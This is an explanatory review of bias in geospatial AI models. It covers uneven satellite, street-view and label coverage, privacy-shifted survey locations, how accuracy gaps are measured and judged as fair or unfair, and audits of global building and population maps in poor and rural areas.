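# Bias in Geospatial AI Models: Sources, Evidence and Mitigation

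## What is a geospatial AI model, and what counts as bias in one?

A geospatial AI model is a machine-learning model that takes in or produces information about particular places on Earth. One such model marks the buildings in a satellite image, and another answers typed questions about a town. Researchers often call the field GeoAI. *From Bias to Accountability* (Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) attributes its fast growth to better AI tools, more geographic data and more computing power. The models' outputs already inform decisions about flood defences, public health and where retailers open new stores.

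Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, describe each item in a dataset as having an observation X (such as a street photograph), its location L, and the true answer y. The model takes X, sometimes together with L, and returns a prediction ŷ. Much of the research on geographic bias compares ŷ with y to see whether the mistakes depend on L.

### What goes in and what comes out

Satellite images are the most familiar input. Each pixel covers a square of ground, ten metres across in the sharpest bands of Sentinel-2, a free European mission that photographs the whole Earth about every five days. The model may return one label for the whole image, such as "forest", or one label for every pixel, which makes a map of land cover, crops or building outlines. Most users want the map. Mapping the world's land once at ten metres per pixel takes nearly 1.5 trillion predictions (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues,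 2024, *Mission Critical*), so almost every prediction is for ground that nobody has checked.

A satellite model can also estimate a number for an area, such as its population density or average wealth. Unlike land cover, wealth isn't directly visible in an image. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that images used for slum detection contain no direct information on poverty, only a built environment whose appearance tends to correlate with it. A model that learns from appearance may therefore underestimate the wealth of a farming village with few large buildings. This suspicion is the reason for urban-rural audits of satellite poverty maps.

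Models can similarly use a street photograph taken by a camera car to estimate a trait of the neighbourhood, such as its typical income or the condition of its housing.

All of these models need labelled examples, which cost money. Earth-observation foundation models are meant to need fewer. Developers first pretrain a large model on unlabelled satellite images, often by hiding most of an image and having the model fill in the missing parts. *EarthView* (Velazquez, Rodriguez López and colleagues, 2025) did this with images from a 15-trillion-pixel dataset. Developers then adapt the model to a task, either by adjusting all of its weights or by using it as a frozen encoder, which means keeping the pretrained weights fixed and training only a small output layer. *GEO-Bench* (Lacoste, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) compared such models on twelve mapping tasks, including detecting brick kilns,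 cashew plantations and New Zealand cattle. In its tests, a large network pretrained on ordinary photographs needed only 2% of the training labels to match a smaller network that started from random weights. This makes pretrained models attractive for countries with few labels, but any imbalance in the pretraining images can carry over into the adapted model.

Language models can answer questions about places without using images. If someone asks for the capital of a country or the population of a district, the model draws on what its training text contained about the place. Older language systems had the narrower task of matching place names in a text to points on a map. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, note that the matching algorithms often favour the larger place, so "Rome" can be mapped to Italy when the writer meant Rome, Georgia.

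### Training, labels and the average

Developers train and test a model on reference data, or labels, which are observations they take as true, such as the crop a surveyor records in a field or the roofs an annotator traces on an image. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its predictions come close to the labels. For testing, developers hold back some labelled places and count how often the model gets them right. These places should resemble the places where people will use the model, but often they don't. Field labels are expensive and tend to come in clusters, so a random split puts test points near training points. Rolf and colleagues warn that this will probably overstate accuracy outside the clusters.

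"Close to the labels" means close on average. Let π stand for a group's share of the training data and R for the model's error in that group. With two groups, the quantity that training pushes down is

R(all) = π(urban) × R(urban) + π(rural) × R(rural).

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of responses by students who are still learning English, explains that a small group contributes little to each training step, so the majority drives the result. The same arithmetic applies to villages. Suppose cities supply 90% of the labels and villages 10%, and an adjustment to the model corrects two urban predictions in every hundred but spoils ten rural ones in every hundred. Average error falls by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 percentage points, so training keeps the adjustment. At these shares, a one-point drop in urban error outweighs any rise in rural error of less than nine points.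 *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss alongside a high loss for a small group.

Training a model to minimize average error favors urban areas over rural ones only when the model has to trade accuracy in one for accuracy in the other. A model flexible enough to learn both, with enough labels from both, can't lower its average error by doing worse in villages, since rural errors count toward the average too. The trade-off becomes likely when rural labels are scarce, or when the same class of land looks quite different from one region to the next.

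Testing on the average has a related weakness. Suppose that a developer tests a land-cover model on 1,000 points, nine-tenths of them urban:

| | Test points | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 900 | 837 | 93% |
| Rural | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The developer correctly reports 90% accuracy, but the model is wrong about more than one in three rural points. These points make up a tenth of the test set and account for 37 of its 100 mistakes. Raising rural accuracy from 63% to 93% would raise overall accuracy by only three points, so the overall figure gives little incentive to fix the problem. The 90% figure also holds only for a mix of nine urban points to one rural. In a province where nine-tenths of the land is rural, the same model would be right 66% of the time.

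### Five things that go by the name of bias

In machine-learning textbooks, "bias" is the error that comes from a model being too simple for its data. People who study geospatial models usually mean something else, and their definitions vary.

Bias sometimes refers to uneven coverage, meaning that a dataset has many images or labels from some places and few from others. This can be measured from the data without running a model.

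Others mean a performance gap, or lower accuracy in one group of places than in another, such as the thirty-point gap between urban and rural areas in the table. Sparse data coverage is an obvious cause, but it doesn't fully determine where a model makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues use one score for how unevenly a dataset's locations are distributed and another for how unevenly a model's successes and failures are distributed among those locations. Two pretrained models tested on the same satellite images had nearly identical location scores, about 561, but their scores for successes and failures were 448 and 16.

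Ordinary accuracy measures ignore whether a prediction is too high or too low, which matters for some uses. Signed error, the prediction minus the truth, shows the direction. Suppose a model's wealth scores are off by ten points in every village of two districts. In one district, half the scores are too high and half are too low, so the average signed error is zero. In the other, every score is too high, so the average is ten. Both districts have the same accuracy, but an aid programme that pays the lowest-scoring villages will pass over the second district.

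"Bias" can also mean unequal shares of some good, such as loans, clinics or aid. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *B-Fair*, distinguish this from accuracy. Demographic parity, a standard from the fairness literature, requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group whatever the true outcomes, whereas other standards concern how often the decisions are wrong. These two kinds of standard can conflict. Suppose that 60% of villages in the north and 20% in the south are poor, and that a model identifies exactly the poor ones. Aid then reaches 60% of northern villages and 20% of southern ones, so the shares are unequal even though the model has made no mistakes. If the programme instead aided 40% of villages in each region, it would have to skip a third of the north's poor villages, and half of the southern villages it aided would not be poor.

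Another kind of bias is stereotyped judgement, which occurs mostly in language models and often has no true answer to compare with. Liu and colleagues describe models that default to particular places. ChatGPT-4o tends to name Canada when a user asks it to name a country, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Japan when researchers asked it to describe people in a specific country. Canada is a correct answer, so the pattern shows up only over many repetitions, as it does when a model keeps rating the people of some region as less clever or less honest than others.

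Review articles add to the confusion because many sort biases by cause. Ghamisi and colleagues list six, grouped by the stage of the work at which each enters. Measurement bias arises, for instance, when a project reduces poverty to an income line and leaves out housing and sanitation. Deployment bias arises when people use a map for a purpose it doesn't suit. These categories explain why errors occur, and a single performance gap may have several causes.

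Wang and colleagues find that most earlier work defines geographic bias as a systematic difference in a model's performance across regions, larger than random fluctuation would produce. This is the most workable definition. It covers both performance gaps and errors that consistently run too high or too low. Uneven coverage can cause such bias, and unequal shares may appear with or without it. The condition about random fluctuation is easy to skip but matters a great deal because many regional test sets are small.

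### When is a gap unfair?

Unequal accuracy does not by itself make a model unfair. For example, a model might give the exact flood risk of every house, and an agency might protect each house whose risk is above 50%. If half the houses in the valley have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, the agency will be wrong about one house in ten. If the risks on the plain are 40% and 60%, it will be wrong about four in ten. The error rate is four times as high on the plain, even though the probabilities are exact and the agency applies the same rule everywhere.

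*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that when risks are spread differently in two groups, a difference in error rates can't show whether anyone has discriminated. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) states the view that follows, that a gap is fair if it comes from legitimate differences between the groups or from the difficulty of the task.

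That seems right for the flood plain but less convincing for maps in general, because the difficulty often results from people's choices. A small hut is hard to find in a ten-metre pixel and much easier to find at thirty centimetres, a resolution that commercial satellite companies sell at a high price. New Zealand gives away aerial images at ten centimetres. Funders can also pay for labels in one region and not in another. If a model does badly in villages because nobody paid for village data, the task is harder there, but that is a poor excuse for the gap.

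Place can also stand in for race or income. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, trace this in the United States to redlining, which meant refusing mortgages and insurance to residents of certain neighbourhoods because of their race or ethnicity. Congress outlawed redlining in housing in 1968, but ZIP codes in many parts of the country still correlate with race. ProPublica found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid higher insurance premiums than equally risky drivers in mostly white ones. Bloomberg found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately left out minority neighbourhoods, and that income alone did not explain the pattern. Removing race from a model's inputs does not solve this, because location can still indicate race, and removing location as well discards information that a lender or insurer may have good reason to use.

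*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) distinguishes biased decisions from unfair outcomes. If an insurer is justified in using ZIP codes, its use of them is not biased. The outcome can still be a racial disparity because racial bias shaped where people live, and the paper counts that disparity as unfair with respect to race even though the insurer did nothing wrong.

Few satellite datasets record race or income, but roofs, roads and plot sizes carry some of that information. A gap in model performance between two kinds of neighbourhood may therefore be a gap between two groups of people. Checking this requires population data. A gap between desert and forest does not necessarily reflect a difference between groups of people.

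### An early expectation, and the gaps found since

There was a reasonable case for thinking that bias would matter little in satellite models. Language models learn from human writing, including its prejudices, whereas a satellite photographs rich and poor districts from the same height. In an appendix to GEO-Bench, Lacoste and colleagues wrote that biases in remote-sensing models were "likely to have much less impact" than those in language models, partly because Sentinel-2 covers the whole planet at a standard resolution. They still expected some fairness problems, since sharper images cost money and long cloudy seasons leave some countries with fewer usable pictures.

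Two years later Velazquez and colleagues repeated the judgement as "considerably lesser impact", with the same hedge and reasons. The two papers share three authors and the passages match almost point for point, so the repetition adds no independent support. The reasons in both papers concern the supply of images, not labels, and Rolf and colleagues report that even the large global label sets are denser in populous parts of the Global North.

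Measurements came later, some of them on GEO-Bench's tasks. *FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) sorted test images into six ecological groups, such as forests and dry lands, and scored three foundation models on each group, using them as frozen encoders. On a land-cover task, Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model from IBM and NASA, scored 90.98% overall and 83.72% in its worst group. On a South African crop-mapping task, the score was 27.30% overall and 18.47% in the desert and dry-scrub group, about a third lower. Part of any such gap is an artefact, because the lowest of several noisy scores will be below the overall score even when a model works equally well everywhere. Noise alone is less likely to explain a gap of a third, but the groups are ecological, so the results don't directly show whether the models work worse in poor places than in rich ones.

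Accuracy gaps like these are only partial evidence against the expectation of Lacoste and colleagues, which was about impact. A model can be less accurate in a desert without harming anyone. Showing that the expectation was mistaken would require gaps that are larger than chance would produce, affect people who stand to lose something, and change what a government or an aid agency does. Because the claim was a comparison with language models, it would also require knowing how badly those models misjudge places.

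## Which places are thinly covered in the images and labels that models learn from?

People usually suspect missing data when a model does worse in some places than in others. Satellites and camera cars don't photograph everywhere equally often, and people label far fewer places than are photographed. Researchers have measured many of these gaps but have rarely trained a model to test how a gap affects its errors. Such tests matter because Wang and colleagues found that a dataset's coverage doesn't fully determine where a model fails.

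### Sharp images from commercial satellites

Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, compared how often satellites could photograph each place with how often they did. They studied the large companies, such as Maxar and Planet, that sell optical images sharper than ten metres per pixel. They simulated the satellites' orbits over 30 days to count how often each place came within reach. For the actual counts, they collected archive records of images from 2017 to 2023.

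The orbits favour places far from the equator. Most imaging satellites pass close to the poles on every circuit, so their tracks crowd together at high latitudes and spread apart in the tropics. For the sharpest images, with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres, the figures for an average satellite were:

| | Possible captures a day | Archived images a day | Share of chances used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 422 | 64 | 14.1% |
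| Americas | 954 | 116 | 11.6% |
| Asia-Pacific | 643 | 135 | 19.8% |
| Europe | 665 | 70 | 10.9% |

Africa is larger than Europe, even with all of Russia included, but companies have fewer chances to photograph it by satellite. They used a slightly larger share of those chances in Africa than in Europe, yet Africa's archive of sharp images is still thinner per square kilometre. Satellite orbits can explain this difference, but a lack of customers can't.

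Customers influence coverage more at a smaller scale, and the evidence is clearest in wars. The archives held no images of the Gaza Strip for September 2023. The number rose sharply after the Hamas attack on Israel in October, with clusters around the site of the music festival massacre at Re'im and the city of Khan Yunis. In November the images shifted south towards Rafah, as the fighting did. Sudan had few images before its civil war began in 2023, and the places with more coverage included an archaeological site, the main port and a dam just across the Ethiopian border. After the war began, the number of images of Khartoum rose strongly. In Ukraine, images built up along the Russian border at the end of 2021, before the invasion, and afterwards moved with the front line.

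Musienko and colleagues read these patterns off maps and ran no statistical test on them. It is still safe to infer that the change in coverage of Gaza came from demand for images, or from companies expecting demand, because the satellites' orbits were the same in October as in September. As a result, a developer who trains a model on whatever sharp images of Sudan the archive holds will largely be using images of a country at war.

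For the world as a whole, the team split the land into 1,726 subnational regions and fitted a linear regression, which predicts a region's number of archived images from its other traits. These were its area, number of households, cloud cover, latitude, longitude and score on the Human Development Index, which combines education, health and standard of living. They rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, so the coefficients are comparable:

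| | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Area | 1.035 |
| Number of households | 0.076 |
| Latitude | 0.010 |
| Cloud cover | 0.008 |
| Human Development Index | 0.007 |

The number of images from a region depends almost entirely on its area, since a bigger region contains more images. With area held fixed, moving from the region with the fewest households to the one with the most raises the image count by 7.6% of its full range. Moving from the least developed region to the most developed raises it by 0.7% of that range. On its own, the development index explains about 2% of the variation in image counts.

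The development effect is also fragile. When the team gave each country its own baseline, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, so it probably reflects differences between countries more than differences between rich and poor provinces of one country. The main regression also leaves out Planet's Dove satellites, a large fleet that photographs land fairly routinely, and including them makes the effect vanish or turn slightly negative. For images with pixels of half a metre or less, the ones that show small buildings, the effect is more than double the main estimate, at 0.016.

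The effect of population is more robust and remains after accounting for country baselines, although it too disappears once images from the Doves are included. The regression supports the modest claim that thinly populated regions have fewer sharp images from the companies that photograph to order. Oddly, cloudier regions have slightly more images. Musienko and colleagues suggest this is because economic hubs often lie on cloudy coasts, but they did not test this.

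Their other summary figure, a Gini coefficient of 0.64 with regions ranked by development, looks much worse. The coefficient is 0 when every region has the same number of images per square kilometre and approaches 1 when a few regions have them all. The most developed tenth of regions had about half the images, and the least developed 40% had a tenth.

Development can explain 2% of the variation and still be associated with inequality this large because the two analyses use different measures. The regression predicts raw image counts, which depend mostly on a region's size, whereas the Gini coefficient uses images per square kilometre and gives a compact city region the same weight as a vast province. In rich countries the capital is often its own region, and a single image that touches a small region raises its density greatly. Some of the 0.64 is therefore probably due to how governments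 draw boundaries. Density is still the more relevant measure for someone who needs a sharp picture of a particular village.

Musienko and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from business considerations. That fits the wars but overstates what their regression found. They suggest that demand might be low in poor regions either because there is less to watch, such as ports and oil tanks, or because people there want images but can't pay for them. Only the second is clearly an injustice, and archive records can't distinguish between them. HeiGIT, a German institute that makes maps for aid organisations, describes the second from experience in *Why access to satellite imagery continues to limit humanitarian aid and research*. It reports that some analyses are possible only in well-covered regions, while areas in the greatest need often stay unmapped. The statement supports a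 campaign for a dedicated humanitarian satellite, so it is testimony from an interested party.

This work establishes that the gap exists, but none of it involved training a model, so the effect on errors was not measured. It is reasonable to guess that the gap affects errors in tasks that need sharp images, such as finding huts.

### Free images and cloud

Landsat, the American government's satellite series, photographs land as systematically as Sentinel-2 does, and its images are also free. Musienko and colleagues left out both programmes because their study focused on sharper images. They accept that gaps in commercial images may matter less in fields such as land management and disaster planning, where people mostly use free ones.

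Even the free archives are somewhat uneven. Landsat 8's operators gave high priority to scenes over the United States. In *Global overview of usable Landsat and Sentinel-2 data for 1982–2023*, Lewińska, Ernst and colleagues (2024) checked 475,150 points on land for each day of that period. They list cloud, snow, limited storage on the satellites and limited download capacity among the reasons some regions have fewer usable images than the orbits would allow.

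Cloud is the main reason clear images are scarce in the tropics. *Towards seamless global 30-meter terrestrial monitoring* (Zhou, Neigh and colleagues, 2025) combined 2022 images from two Landsat and two Sentinel-2 satellites. Together, the satellites photographed the average place every 1.6 days, and the average place in the tropics every 2.2 days. After the team discarded cloudy and otherwise poor images, the median place had 64 clear views in the year, and the tropics had the fewest. The high Arctic had the most between March and September but none in winter, when the sun is too low.

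Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*, counted clear views for every 30-metre square across 59.4 million square kilometres. The median square had 15 in 2017, when most of the data still came from Landsat, and 49 in both 2019 and 2021, with Sentinel-2 contributing fully. They checked 300 points by eye and found that their automatic count was about 6% too low. The number of views needed depends on the task, but they cite earlier work suggesting that seven a year can be enough for a good analysis of change over time. By that standard at least three-quarters of the tropics are well supplied, since only a quarter of the squares had fewer than 32 views in 2021.

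An annual forest map can do without most of the images lost to cloud, but a system meant to raise the alarm while loggers are still at work can't. Flores-Anderson and colleagues recorded the year's longest wait for a clear view of each square. It averaged about 120 days in the parts of Oceania where deforestation is advancing and about 100 days in the equivalent parts of Asia. Trees felled at the start of such a wait can go unnoticed for more than three months. Crop maps probably have a similar problem, because rain-fed crops grow in the cloudy season. The team recommends adding radar images, which work through cloud.

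They did not test an alert system, so the delay is inferred from the gaps. The inference is fairly direct, because an optical system can't detect a clearing it has no picture of. It is much less certain that fewer views lead to more errors in models that classify land from a year's worth of images.

### Street photographs

Street photographs cover cities in Europe and North America better than cities in Latin America and Africa, and companies often skip small towns. Within a city, camera cars are more likely to photograph busy, dense or wealthy streets, and they can't enter informal settlements that have no roads for them. *Coverage and bias of street view imagery in mapping the urban environment* (Fan, Feng and Biljecki, 2025) collects these findings from earlier studies, then examines what the photographs miss in a city where nearly every street has them.

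In a study of Google Street View coverage in London, researchers used camera positions about 50 metres apart. From each one, they drew lines of sight to points up to 50 metres away, spaced every two metres along the outlines of buildings, and excluded lines that crossed another building. They then checked the photographs and dropped the directions in which trees, vehicles or other objects filled more of the view than buildings did. The cameras reached 62.4% of buildings and captured an average of 12.4% of a building's facade.

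High road coverage does not guarantee high building coverage. In most parts of the study area, the images covered between 80% and 100% of the road length, but in many of the same small areas they showed fewer than half of the buildings. The poorly covered areas were mostly residential neighbourhoods away from the centre, along with stretches of the Thames. Offices, industrial buildings and mixed-use blocks were overrepresented in the images, while homes were underrepresented. In areas with a variety of buildings, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of homes increased their share of the views by only about 7.4 points.

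The exact percentages depend on the settings. More closely spaced cameras would capture more, and the analysis used flat outlines, so it ignored upper storeys visible above a lower building in front. Fan and colleagues also studied only parts of London where the building map is over 90% complete. The direction of the skew is more likely than the exact percentages to carry over to other cities, but it may not. A model that estimates a neighbourhood's income from such photographs will be given too many shopfronts and too few homes, which could well distort its estimates, though Fan and colleagues did not test such a model.

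In *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025) measured how evenly images from Google Street View and Mapillary, a platform for volunteers' photographs, cover the roads of 28 cities. They used OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world, to work out where the images would lie if cars drove every road equally often, then measured how far the real images departed from that pattern. One of their measures, the earth mover's distance, calculates how many images would have to move, and how far, to match it.

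Los Angeles and Tokyo have almost the same share of their streets on Google Street View, but the earth mover's distance, which here measures how unevenly the images are spread, is about five times as large for Los Angeles. A suburban street in an over-photographed part of Los Angeles, such as Beverly Hills, may have 12 to 14 images, while a similar street in an under-photographed part, such as Compton, may have only four or five. Cities in the Global South tended to have a smaller share of their streets covered, but their images were not spread more unevenly than those of northern cities. Mapillary's coverage was mostly worse than Google's, and often poor in all neighbourhoods.

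Wealth may not explain uneven coverage in every city as it seems to in Beverly Hills and Compton. In Johannesburg, Google's images were dense in Midrand and Randburg and sparse in Soweto, while Mapillary's showed the opposite pattern. Household income predicted the spread of Google's images there no better than assuming even coverage did. Amsterdam's municipality runs its own photography and intends to treat every neighbourhood equally, but the centre was still over-photographed. Alpherts and colleagues interviewed six people who manage the data or its collection, but no drivers, and found mundane causes. Traffic and obstructions in the centre force cars to leave and return another day. The software removes near-duplicate pictures only if the car took them on the same day, so both sets stay in. From 2023, three contractors each covered a separate part of the city in different months, with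 cameras of 100, 72 and 48 megapixels, so a model could mistake a difference in equipment or season for a difference between neighbourhoods.

Training on pairs of images can also widen differences in coverage. Some models learn to recognise a place, or changes to it, from pairs of pictures of the same spot. Four pictures make six pairs and twelve make 66, so a threefold difference in pictures becomes an elevenfold difference in training examples. Alpherts and colleagues did not measure how this affects a model's accuracy. Developers can avoid widening the gap by capping the number of pairs per spot.

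Test sets have the same geographic imbalance. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) introduces a benchmark for how well language models can tell where a photograph was taken. It includes a set of street-level images sampled for geographic variety, but 52.0% of them come from Europe, 17.9% from North America, 4.2% from South America and 2.4% from Africa. If a model correctly locates half of the 148 African images, its true success rate in Africa could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. With the 3,201 European images, the range would be less than two points either way. Small regional samples therefore make it hard to tell whether a model's accuracy differs between regions.

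### Where the labelled datasets come from

Labels cost more than images and are spread less evenly around the world. In *There Is No Data Like More Data*, Schmitt, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) catalogued about 400 datasets for machine learning with satellite, aerial and drone images, and identified the location of roughly 300. A quarter of these had samples from around the world. Europe alone accounted for 21%, North America for 18%, Asia for 10%, Africa for 5%, South America for 4% and Australia for 1%. Most of the others were synthetic or covered scattered places.

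These figures are shares of datasets, so a dataset with a thousand images counts as much as one with a million. A "global" dataset may also have most of its samples in a few countries. The catalogue therefore shows the general pattern of coverage, but not how many labels there are per square kilometre in a country such as Mali.

BigEarthNet, one of the most widely used collections, shows why the imbalance persists. Its images, about 549,000 in total, all come from ten European countries. Its makers needed no fieldwork because they could take the labels from CORINE, a land-cover map that European governments had already produced. Datasets tend to appear where such maps already exist. *BigEarthNet.txt* (2026), which adds written descriptions to the images, lists the restriction to ten countries as a limitation and mentions plans to extend it. *BELDE* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026) provides more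 than a million labelled images, again only from Europe. *GeoMeld* (2026) describes a clear tilt towards North America and Europe in the existing archives, and introduces a dataset with deliberate extra sampling in Africa, South America and Asia.

One kind of error can be predicted without an experiment. BigEarthNet's labels come from a list of land types that suits Europe and has no separate entries for types that are rare or absent there, such as oil-palm plantations. A model that can answer only with these labels will mislabel every oil-palm plantation in Indonesia, or at best give it a vaguer label, however many images it was trained on.

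Showing that a shortage of labels causes errors is harder for land types that do appear in the list. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, come closer than the studies of coverage. They found that ImageNet and Open Images, two huge collections of ordinary photographs, lean towards America and Europe, and that models trained on them behaved differently depending on where a photograph came from. This is relevant to maps because developers often start from a network trained on ordinary photographs. But pictures from different countries also differ in how hard they are to classify, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing data.

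Hossain and colleagues measured performance gaps between ecological regions, but they scored finished models and did not vary how many labels each region supplied, so their results cannot show whether scarce labels caused the gaps. Models may do poorly in deserts because few labels come from them, or because crops there are sparse and look like the surrounding soil. Separating these explanations would require training the same model with different numbers of desert labels and testing it on the same desert points each time. Hossain and colleagues could also score models only on the regions present in each dataset, and some datasets lacked several of the six regions. A worst-group score on a European benchmark therefore covers only groups within Europe.

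### Labels that are incomplete or in the wrong place

A place can have many labels of poor quality. Many annotators label places by looking at sharp images on Google Earth or Bing Maps, and researchers check global land-cover maps the same way. Lesiv, See and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Spatial and Temporal Availability of Very High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, found that both services had much better coverage in places such as the United States, Europe and India than elsewhere. They withdrew this preprint and published a version of the study in the journal *Land*. The coverage findings are now old, but annotators without a sharp image still have to guess or leave the place out.

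Volunteers draw OpenStreetMap, which supplies labels for buildings and roads, and they have mapped some places far more completely than others. Fan and colleagues kept to well-mapped parts of London because building data elsewhere are not always complete. Alpherts and colleagues noticed that in Accra the map included the larger access roads but not some of the smaller roads branching off them. These gaps also weaken their own measurement there, because a road missing from the map can't be counted as a road without photographs.

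Buildings missing from the map distort both training and testing. In training, an unmapped house counts as empty ground, so the model learns that such roofs are not buildings. In testing, a correct detection of an unmapped house counts as an error. Suppose that a city district and a rural district have 100 buildings each, and that OpenStreetMap volunteers have mapped 90 in the city and 30 in the countryside. A model finds 90 of the 100 in each district and makes no false detections. If the volunteers' omissions are random, 81 of the model's finds in the city and 27 in the countryside will match the map. Measured precision, the share of finds that match the reference data, is then 90% in the city and 30% in the countryside, although the model is equally good in both. Studies that report an urban-rural gap based on OpenStreetMap need to rule out incomplete mapping as the cause.

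Many projects that estimate poverty from satellite images take their labels from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in clusters, each roughly a village or a city block. To protect respondents' privacy, the survey programme publishes inexact coordinates for these clusters. It shifts urban coordinates by up to two kilometres and rural ones by up to five, except for one rural cluster in a hundred, which it shifts by up to ten.

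A researcher who crops a satellite image around the published point may therefore get the wrong village. If every distance up to the limit is equally likely, the true location is within one kilometre of the published point for half of the urban clusters and only a fifth of the rural ones. A larger image solves this but mixes the village with its surroundings. The shift does more harm where wealth changes quickly over a few kilometres, and may do very little in an evenly poor district.

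Shifting label locations to protect privacy affects testing as well as training, since a correct estimate for the place in the image can count as a mistake when the label belongs to a village four kilometres away. Rural scores fall more than urban ones because rural locations are shifted further. Part of the measured accuracy gap between urban and rural areas in a poverty map may therefore come from the privacy rule rather than the model.

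Annotators who don't know a region are another source of bad labels. Someone who has never seen a fallow field in the Sahel may consistently mark it as bare soil. Nobody knows how common this is, because researchers who publish a new dataset usually describe its images in detail but, as Schmitt and colleagues found, say little about how they obtained the labels. Schmitt and colleagues also point out that if the same annotators label the training and test data, a model that copies their mistakes scores well. Accuracy figures therefore can't reveal this kind of bias until someone checks the labels in the field.

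### Data that leave out gender

Some gaps concern people within a place. For *Replicating Gender Bias from Above*, a policy brief for a United Nations forum, Deen, Rojas Guerrero and colleagues (2022) searched a large research database and found 221 articles from 2015 to 2021 that mention both Earth observation and the UN's development goals. Gender equality is one of those goals, but "gender" was absent from their map of the articles' main keywords. This is evidence of what researchers had been studying, but it doesn't show that any map made from Earth observation data was wrong.

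Deen and colleagues give the example of a refugee camp map that may place every toilet correctly but leave out what matters most to the women living there, which is that a distant toilet raises their risk of assault at night. Their second example is crop insurance, where some insurers use satellite images to judge losses after a disaster. Women who farm small plots often have less access to equipment, and they argue that an insurer who relies on the images alone, without knowing whose crops they show, may misjudge the damage and the compensation.

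Deen and colleagues did not measure how large such mistakes are or how often they happen. In principle, one could check by comparing the insurer's estimates with the actual harvests, separately for women's and men's plots. But satellite images don't show who farms a field, so the comparison needs a survey or a land register that records it.

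## Are maps of buildings, land cover and population less accurate in poor and rural places?

Building maps are usually less accurate in Africa and Asia than in the Americas. It is less clear whether they are worse in rural areas or in cities, because the same map can be less accurate in villages on one measure and in dense cities on another. Researchers disagree about whether population maps undercount rural people or only put them in slightly the wrong place.

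### Buildings

Several organisations publish building maps that cover much of the world, and aid agencies use them where a country has no good register. Models generate many of the outlines from satellite images. Google's *Open Buildings* lists 1.8 billion detections in Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, but leaves out richer regions.

Completeness is the share of real buildings that appear on a map. Positional accuracy is how close a mapped outline lies to the real one. An outline that is two metres off matters to someone laying a cable, but hardly at all to someone estimating how many people a flood will reach. The flood estimate needs a complete map. Completeness doesn't account for mapped buildings that don't exist.

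*Auditing geospatial datasets for biases* (Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg, 2024) checked four datasets that a humanitarian team might use to estimate damage and distribute aid: Google Open Buildings, Microsoft's building footprints, OpenStreetMap, and Overture Maps, which merges OpenStreetMap with other sources. It compared places in Tanzania and the Philippines by wealth, population density, how urban they were and the size of their buildings. The fairness standard was equality of opportunity, under which a dataset should find the same share of the real buildings in every group.

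The datasets were less accurate than the team had expected, and accuracy differed most between urban and rural places. In Tanzania, the accuracy of OpenStreetMap and Overture was also particularly unequal by wealth and population density. Yet OpenStreetMap was one of the two best datasets overall, counting both missed and false buildings. The other was Google's, after the team removed low-confidence detections. A dataset that is a sensible choice for a whole country can therefore be a poor choice for some of its districts. The types of bias also differed across datasets and between the two countries, so a dataset that treats groups evenly in the Philippines may not do so in Tanzania.

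Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*, compared Microsoft's building footprints with OpenStreetMap's in Accra, Nairobi, Caracas, Berlin and Houston, and did the same for Google's footprints in the first three cities. Microsoft's map matched 89% of OpenStreetMap's buildings in Houston, but only 46% in Accra, 45% in Berlin, 41% in Caracas and 25% in Nairobi. Where buildings matched, their outlines overlapped best in Houston and Berlin. The researchers suggest that the datasets may under-represent cities like Accra and Caracas.

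The match rates are weak evidence that building maps are less accurate in poor places, since Berlin does no better than Accra. OpenStreetMap is also an unreliable reference in some of these cities because it is incomplete. In Accra it has about 292,000 buildings to Microsoft's 1.3 million, and in Caracas about 12,000 to Microsoft's 179,000. Most of the extra buildings are probably real ones that volunteers haven't drawn yet. In Nairobi, however, OpenStreetMap has about 500,000 buildings and Microsoft only 326,000, so Microsoft's model has probably missed many. Positional accuracy hardly differed between rich and poor cities. Matching corners lay 1.2 to 1.4 metres apart on average in all five, although this covers only buildings that both maps contain.

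*Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) used better reference data, 1.49 million buildings that trained analysts had traced by hand on sharp commercial images. It compared the building area in small grid cells with the area given by four global products: TEMPO, Microsoft's grid of building density; the Global Building Atlas (GBA), which combines model-drawn outlines with existing maps; GHSL, the European Commission's grid of built-up land; and Overture. The table gives the signed error in total building area.

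| | TEMPO | GBA | Overture | GHSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | −4% | −8% | −13% | +38% |
| Upper-middle-income | −12% | −20% | −35% | +3% |
| Lower-middle-income | +19% | +16% | +18% | +106% |
| Low-income | −11% | −16% | −24% | +32% |
| Under 50 people per km² | −3% | −12% | −18% | +37% |
| 50 to 300 people per km² | −3% | −12% | −20% | +32% |
| 300 to 1,500 people per km² | −3% | −9% | −15% | +32% |
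| 1,500 or more people per km² | −13% | −14% | −25% | +15% |

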